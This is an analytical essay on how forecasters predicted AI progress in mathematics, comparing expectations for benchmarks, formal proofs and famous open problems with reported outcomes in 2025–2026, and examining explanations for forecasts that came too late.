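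Two Millennium problems were solved in autumn 2026. At the previous rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of two or more that year would have been about one in 1,300. This estimate treats the solutions as independent, but rumours about one group's work led OpenAI to start its own. Even so, luck is a poor explanation. The rate has therefore risen, but its new value is unknown. Other lists of problems add little evidence because the lists overlap. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is also on Hilbert's and Smale's lists.

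A record can also barely change for years and then improve suddenly. METR saw no acceleration in the exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. Between 2010 and 2024, people lowered the best known upper bound on it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In November, Andreas Maier reported OpenAI's proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25, which rules out any further improvement.

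Enough Erdős problems are solved to calculate a monthly rate, but the dates of the solutions are unreliable. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month, but some of them had been solved years earlier. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that people had solved around 50 with the aid of AI by late March 2026. Solving that many would take about nine months at the earlier rate, but growing attention to the list probably raised the number too. METR dated each solution by the paper that Bloom cites, although Bloom warns against using his site this way. It found that the rate rose in 2024, which it can't explain, and rose again in 2026, alongside many AI solutions.

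Paper counts are more precise but less informative. New combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, including 6% that credited it with a substantial research contribution. AI makes papers easier to write, so twice as many papers may not contain twice as much mathematics. Authors may also have become more willing to admit using AI.

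In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) estimated in December that AI, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. OpenAI's October release alone claims full or partial solutions to 372. Any count depends on how important a problem must be to be included, and a change in that standard could look like a change in pace. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes one way to weigh results, in which mathematicians sort open problems into tiers of significance before AI attempts them.

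The number of failures matters as well. Understanding AI reported in August that AI had solved three of the 50 problems in that collection, mostly less interesting ones. OpenAI's October model fully or partly solved about 9% of the problems it attempted, while Leech and colleagues give a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate in October does not mean that AI got worse at mathematics, because the rates can't be compared without knowing how hard each set of problems was.

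Extrapolating from raw counts can produce very inaccurate forecasts. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that, at that pace, at least a million problems would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Which kinds of task show acceleration

The evidence that progress has accelerated is strongest for problems with known answers. Epoch AI's mathematics index shows a clear speed-up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and the speed-up remains after a reasonable check for release dates. Evidence of another speed-up in 2026 is weak because it comes mostly from FrontierMath, while the index seems to have kept rising at roughly the same pace.

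AI also improved faster at short formal proofs after mid-2024, judging by miniF2F, although differences in the number of attempts make the size of the change uncertain. AI agents took days to formalize whole theories, a kind of project that had taken teams of people years, but two AI projects in one summer and autumn are too few to show a trend.

AI's contribution to open problems has clearly accelerated since 2025, when it had produced hardly any important proofs. Whether it is still accelerating is unknown, because companies release results in large batches at times of their own choosing, and First Proof has had only two rounds, with different problems and rules. In September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August, with a fixed budget for every AI system. Repeated attempts on that set would give a success rate that companies can't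 raise by announcing only their successes.

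## Why most of the forecasts were late and some were not

AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks rose faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024, so forecasts that extended the older trend were bound to be late. That speed-up doesn't explain every late forecast, because the Hypermind crowd had already badly underestimated progress on MATH in 2022, and some forecasts made well after the speed-up were late too. Some forecasts gave the chance of a result by a deadline later than the date it was achieved. For these, the last column shows the implied chance by that date, assuming the same chance every month.

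| Forecaster | Made | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow by about three years |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of gold by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| XPT experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of gold by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
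| Metaculus users | July 2022 | 74% on MATH by June 2023 | 69.6% | Too fast by 4 points |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | A Millennium-type problem in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow by about 28 years |
| AI Digest respondents | Around January 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | A Millennium problem in perhaps 18 months | 20 months | Too fast by two months |
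| Litt | March 2025 | 25% chance of *Annals*-quality papers by 2030 | By February 2026 he expected to lose | Probably too slow |
| An Epoch AI researcher | May 2025 | Over 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 50% in early 2026 | Too fast by a few months |
| LEAP experts | Mid-2025 | 31% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 | 40.7%, then 50% in early 2026 | Too slow by 10 points, then by over a year |
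| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 20% chance of a Millennium problem by 2030 | Proof in September 2026 | Too slow (implied 4%) |
| Manifold traders | April 2026 | 63% chance of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by the end of 2028 | August 2026 | Too slow (implied 11%) |
| Tao | October 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis in about 2050 | November 2026 | Too slow by about 24 years |

Ten of these 14 forecasts were too slow, three were too fast and one was almost exact. The three that were too fast missed by a few points or months, while several of the slow ones missed by years or decades. Most of the close forecasts looked about a year ahead and started from a recent benchmark score. The Hypermind crowd did the same in 2021, but its forecast was not close.

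### Benjamin Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd compared what four groups had expected with what AI had done over the previous 18 months, in mathematics and elsewhere. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had expected too much, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

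The same pattern appeared outside mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average in every group, but AI had scored 53% a year before the deadline. He reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

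Todd's ranking covers a short period of fast progress, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. His rule for company leaders is also generous, since a prediction still passes if the event takes three times as long as predicted.

The leaders' forecasts look worse under a stricter test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades prominent predictions as hits or misses, and it had settled five by August. The only hit was the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce. None of those three is about mathematics, and the grades don't distinguish a prediction that comes true a few months late from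 one that never does. Still, the leaders' record seems to be good mainly on what models can do, and less so on how quickly workplaces change.

### Exponential growth

One popular explanation is that people don't grasp exponential growth. The psychological evidence for this is strong. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss students about a disease with 974 cases, growing by 26% a day. After 30 days there would be

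974 × 1.26³⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 cases

The median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students who saw this version answered too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day, instead of 26% of the latest total, gives about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct one.

Other experiments have also found that people underestimate growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans underestimated the growth in coronavirus cases over the previous five days by 45.7%. Econlib (2009) describes a study of long-run economic growth in which about nine in ten participants answered below the true figure of 239%, although experts underestimated it less. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar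 and Timmers, 1978) suggests that more data doesn't help.

However, people's answers depend heavily on how the question is put. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth rate to students as cases doubling every three days, the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Lammers and colleagues had people estimate a 15-day rise in five steps of three days, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made a single estimate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 volunteers, people underestimated growth most when they saw it on an ordinary chart and came close to the right answer when they saw it on a logarithmic one.

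The bias fits the AI forecasts less well than it first seems to. A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. Revenue can, but AI Digest's respondents didn't assume it would grow in a straight line. Many explicitly multiplied, but by too little. LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about METR's time horizon. Their forecast for the end of 2026 matched the long-run exponential trend, but AI was improving faster than that and had nearly reached their figure by May.

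The experiments also suggest that people should do better when asked for a date than when asked for an amount. Surveys of AI researchers show slight signs of this. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing all human tasks, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked for the probability within 40 years, the median was only 30%. Sarma and colleagues find that framing alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. But the worst errors in mathematics, the forecasts of 2050 and 2054, were answers to questions that asked for a date.

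So exponential growth bias probably made some forecasts worse, particularly among the public. It can't be the main reason that experts were late.

### Starting from an old model

A better explanation is that many forecasters misjudged what AI could already do. Litt gave this reason for his own error. In 2022 a public model already scored higher on MATH than the Hypermind crowd expected anyone to reach by June. LEAP's participants started from a FrontierMath score of 19%, even though OpenAI had already reported about 24%.

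For AI companies' revenue, it is possible to estimate how much the old starting point mattered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the $4.7 billion shown to respondents used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times that figure. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given

$6.4 billion × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

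The result was $30.4 billion, so in proportional terms about half of the error came from the old figure and the other half from underestimating growth.

Forecasters can overestimate progress even when their information is out of date. Some respondents to the same survey based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on a score of 55%, because the organisers took several weeks to add o3's score of 71.7%. The median forecast was still seven points too high.

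A wrong starting point also matters less the further ahead people look. LEAP's experts expected FrontierMath scores to rise by 12 points a year. If they had started five points higher and kept that pace, they would have expected a score of 50% about five months sooner, in early 2027, but AI reached it in early 2026. Tao's forecast is even harder to explain by a wrong starting point, because he gave it after OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof.

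### The record of human mathematicians

For problems that nobody has solved, forecasters have little to go on except how long people have taken. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years after the prize began. If solutions keep arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the 5.3 years between LEAP's survey and the end of 2030 is

1 − e^(−5.3/25) ≈ 19%

The median LEAP expert said 20%, which is almost exactly the figure you get by ignoring AI and assuming that mathematics will carry on as before. This may be a coincidence, because 20% is a round number and few of the experts are likely to have done this calculation. For 2040 the same calculation gives 46%, and the experts said 60%, so they did expect AI to make a difference eventually.

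Forecasters may also have expected slow progress on formal proofs because teams of specialists had needed many years to formalize a single theorem. Even the Claude agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem overestimated how long their own steps would take.

This can't explain the errors on MATH or FrontierMath, where forecasters had AI's own scores to extrapolate. But a different base rate would have helped there. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading AI benchmarks are often saturated within two years of release. FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, and the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Someone who knew only how long AI benchmarks tend to last could have beaten most of LEAP's panel. The same rule would have predicted too fast a pace for MATH, which took nearly four years to saturate.

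The human record supported Metaculus users' low forecast, a 1% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem before July 2025, and it is still a reasonable starting point for forecasts about P versus NP.

### Doubts about creativity

Many people who expected slow progress on open problems thought language models could only recombine known techniques. Todd had a milder version of this doubt. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing genuinely new insights.

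FrontierMath scores were still around 50% in early 2026, yet by May an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Doubts about AI's creativity therefore explain a good part of the error in forecasts about open problems.

Doubts about AI's creativity explain little about the other late forecasts. Turning a published proof into Lean takes a lot of patience and comparatively few new ideas, but forecasts of that were also late. School competition problems need less originality than research, yet the forecasts for them included one of the largest errors in the table. Doubts about creativity also led to some good predictions. Christiano thought language models would struggle with hard combinatorics, and in 2025 none of them solved the Olympiad's sixth problem.

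### A training method suited to checkable answers

Forecasters may also have missed how well mathematics suits reinforcement learning. After the 2025 Olympiad, Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made this case in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*.

Hilton starts from the fact that a computer can check mathematical work cheaply. In board games and video games, where a program can also tell at once who has won, researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that beat every human. To go beyond people in mathematics, he argued, a developer can't rely on a fixed set of human-written problems and needs two things:

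- a way to generate new problems automatically, varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and with a gradual increase in difficulty, so that the model always has something just within reach;
- a reliable translation between ordinary and formal mathematics, so that the model can't earn rewards for arguments that merely look right.

Hilton thought both were close. Running a small business is different, because it may take months to find out whether a decision was good. He therefore thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that it could prove or disprove, within a few hours, anything a human mathematician could settle in ten years.

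Some readers doubted that translation into formal proofs would matter so much. One thought the Olympiad results had come from models' skill at checking ordinary written proofs, a skill that would also help in fields without anything like Lean. Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not driven those results, but he still expected models to need some source of certainty once they went beyond human ability. Later results partly support both views. The Riemann proof was in Lean from the start, but more than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof. Another reader objected that the real difficulty in mathematics is deciding what to prove, which no program can check.

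One reader quoted a scenario that the blogger L Rudolf L published in February 2025. In it, AI easily wins Olympiad gold and Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem almost entirely with AI, in 2025 or 2026, because "you can just check the proof". The scenario named the wrong company but was otherwise very close. It gave no probability, so it can't be scored like the other forecasts, but L Rudolf L reasoned from the fact that proofs can be checked and got the right answer when most people did not.

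Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 fit the same pattern. In January she, having placed third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, predicted what AI would do that year in five areas. In August she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, her two categories about games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Several AI systems had a perfect Olympiad score, but she did not know of any AI that had planned a wedding from start to finish.

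Checkable answers don't explain the 2022 error on MATH, because Minerva learned from human-written text, without reinforcement learning. Forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, even though a computer can check the answers there too. Checkability helps explain why mathematics moved faster than other kinds of work after 2024, but forecasters can't reliably use it to predict a particular score a year ahead.

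### Reputation

Experts may have given cautious forecasts to avoid looking foolish, since predicting fast progress drew some criticism. Todd says that many people accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, and people Cotra respects told her that her forecasts for 2026 were probably somewhat too bullish.

But people who had less to lose from a bold forecast did not predict faster progress. The XPT paid participants for accuracy, and its superforecasters gave a lower chance of Olympiad gold than its experts did. In LEAP's survey, members of the public had no professional reputation at stake, yet they expected slower progress on FrontierMath than the experts did.

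Other people's reputations may have mattered more. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, so many LEAP participants dismissed Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem. Mayland took it seriously and gave twice the median probability for 2030. Company leaders see unreleased models, so a forecaster who ignores them completely loses information that is hard to get elsewhere.

### How many surprises were there?

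All of the explanations above depend on the forecasts being biased. The XPT seems to offer striking evidence that they were. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its superforecasters gave four AI outcomes, all of which happened, probabilities ranging from 2.3% to 20.1%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000.

That calculation treats the outcomes as unrelated, but better language models caused all four. Suppose a superforecaster thought there was a 5% chance of a breakthrough in language models by 2025. With a breakthrough, she would have given Olympiad gold a 30% chance, the MATH and MMLU results 80% each, and the QuALITY result 90%. Without one, she would have thought each much less likely, so that her overall probabilities came out exactly as the superforecasters' did. Her chance of seeing all four is then

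0.05 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.9%

plus a negligible amount for the case without a breakthrough. This is nearly 300 times as likely as 3 in 100,000, although none of the four separate probabilities has changed. The invented numbers only illustrate the point, but any reasonable ones would give a similar picture. She made one serious mistake, about language models, and it cost her four times.

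The ten late forecasts in the table can be traced to roughly three developments: language models that learned from mathematical text in 2022, reasoning models from late 2024, and the models that began to solve famous problems in 2026. If forecasters were as likely to be too fast as too slow about each development, they would be too slow about all three one time in eight, so being late on all three is only weak evidence of a bias. The size of the errors is better evidence, because several results were far outside what people had thought likely.

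### Which forecasts people hear about

Progress also makes a better story when it is faster than expected. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), an article about the XPT, followed its headline with "They were all wrong." Participants in the tournament had also expected too much of climate technology, and its most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, but neither fact makes much of a headline. No one wrote an article when AI had not solved a Millennium problem by July 2025, although Metaculus users had expected it to.

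Timing produces a similar distortion. A forecast of 2050 can be proved too slow at any time before then, but it can't be proved too fast until 2050 has passed. So nearly all the long-range forecasts that have already failed must have been too slow. If P versus NP is still open after 2072, the median forecast of 2072 will have been too fast, but it can't appear in the table yet.

Scoring every forecast on a list fixed in advance avoids both problems, and such lists show much less bias. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, but they had overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers.

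Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, reviewed 32 milestones whose dates AI researchers had estimated in 2016. By his reading, the researchers expected about nine to have happened by early 2023, and ten had. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the same survey, also concluded that the experts' overall view of progress was about right.

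These lists are older than most of AI's results in mathematics. Prieto points out that most of his questions closed before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. The lists also cover AI as a whole, so forecasts about benchmarks could still be biased, as Prieto found.

Cotra's list is more recent. She gave each of five easier tasks about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and each of five harder ones about 20%. That comes to five expected successes:

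5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

By mid-August she counted three of the easier tasks as done or probably done. She also thought AI had met one harder goal in spirit, producing a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. She had expected five by the end of the year, so four by mid-August was somewhat ahead of schedule. She estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

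### Should forecasters shift every date earlier?

Levermore found that moving every date in the 2016 survey earlier, to correct for lateness, would have made the forecasts less accurate. The experts' original dates had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). Making every milestone arrive 1.2 times sooner worsened the score slightly, to 0.21, while making them all 1.2 times later worsened it to 0.25. A factor of 1.5 gave about 0.26 for earlier dates and a similar score for later ones.

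The same test gives a less clear result for the benchmark forecasts. The third column shows what each group would have predicted if it had expected a gain 1.5 times as large.

| Forecast | Original | With 1.5 times the gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Metaculus users, MATH, June 2023 | 74% | 86% | 69.6% |
| AI Digest, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 48% | 40.7% |
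| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 37% | 40.7% |

The correction improves LEAP's forecast and makes the three from Metaculus and AI Digest clearly worse. It barely reduces the Hypermind error, which was by far the largest. It would not have fixed Tao's forecast either, since cutting 24 years by a third leaves 16. A correction large enough to fix the worst errors would make the other forecasts much worse.

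Forecasts that are too optimistic about AI progress can miss by a lot. In Prieto's tournament, when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the group had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen in the higher range as in the lower one. In the AI Digest survey, some people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible score by Epoch AI's calculation. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, slightly more than the 87% of problems that at least one model tested by Epoch AI had solved. Naskręcki's million solved problems and the sudden jump in the P versus NP market may be more recent examples.

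Many forecasters have also already moved their dates earlier. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Someone who now subtracts a few more years because the old forecasts were late may be correcting for a mistake that forecasters have already corrected.

There is a better case for giving fast outcomes more probability while leaving the central forecast alone. Suppose a forecaster gets a score of ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she raises the chance of a surprising result from 2.3% to 10%, she gains

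ln(0.10/0.023) ≈ 1.47

when it happens, and loses

ln(0.977/0.90) ≈ 0.08

when it doesn't. The change pays off if such results occur more than about 5% of the time. A forecaster doesn't have to believe that AI will solve a famous problem next year to think that 2.3% is too confident.

Correcting a specific mistake also seems to work better than moving every date. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had fixed his two errors, about the recent trend and about small early gains on benchmarks, by the end of 2025. In October, his forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 looked on track, while most people's were already too low. But he thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

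Cotra decided against mechanically moving all her forecasts earlier. She had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also makes them easier for AI, so reaching them early is weaker evidence about harder goals. A uniform adjustment would have improved her forecast for mathematics, but it would also have brought forward her date for the first wedding planned by AI, which she still considers far off.
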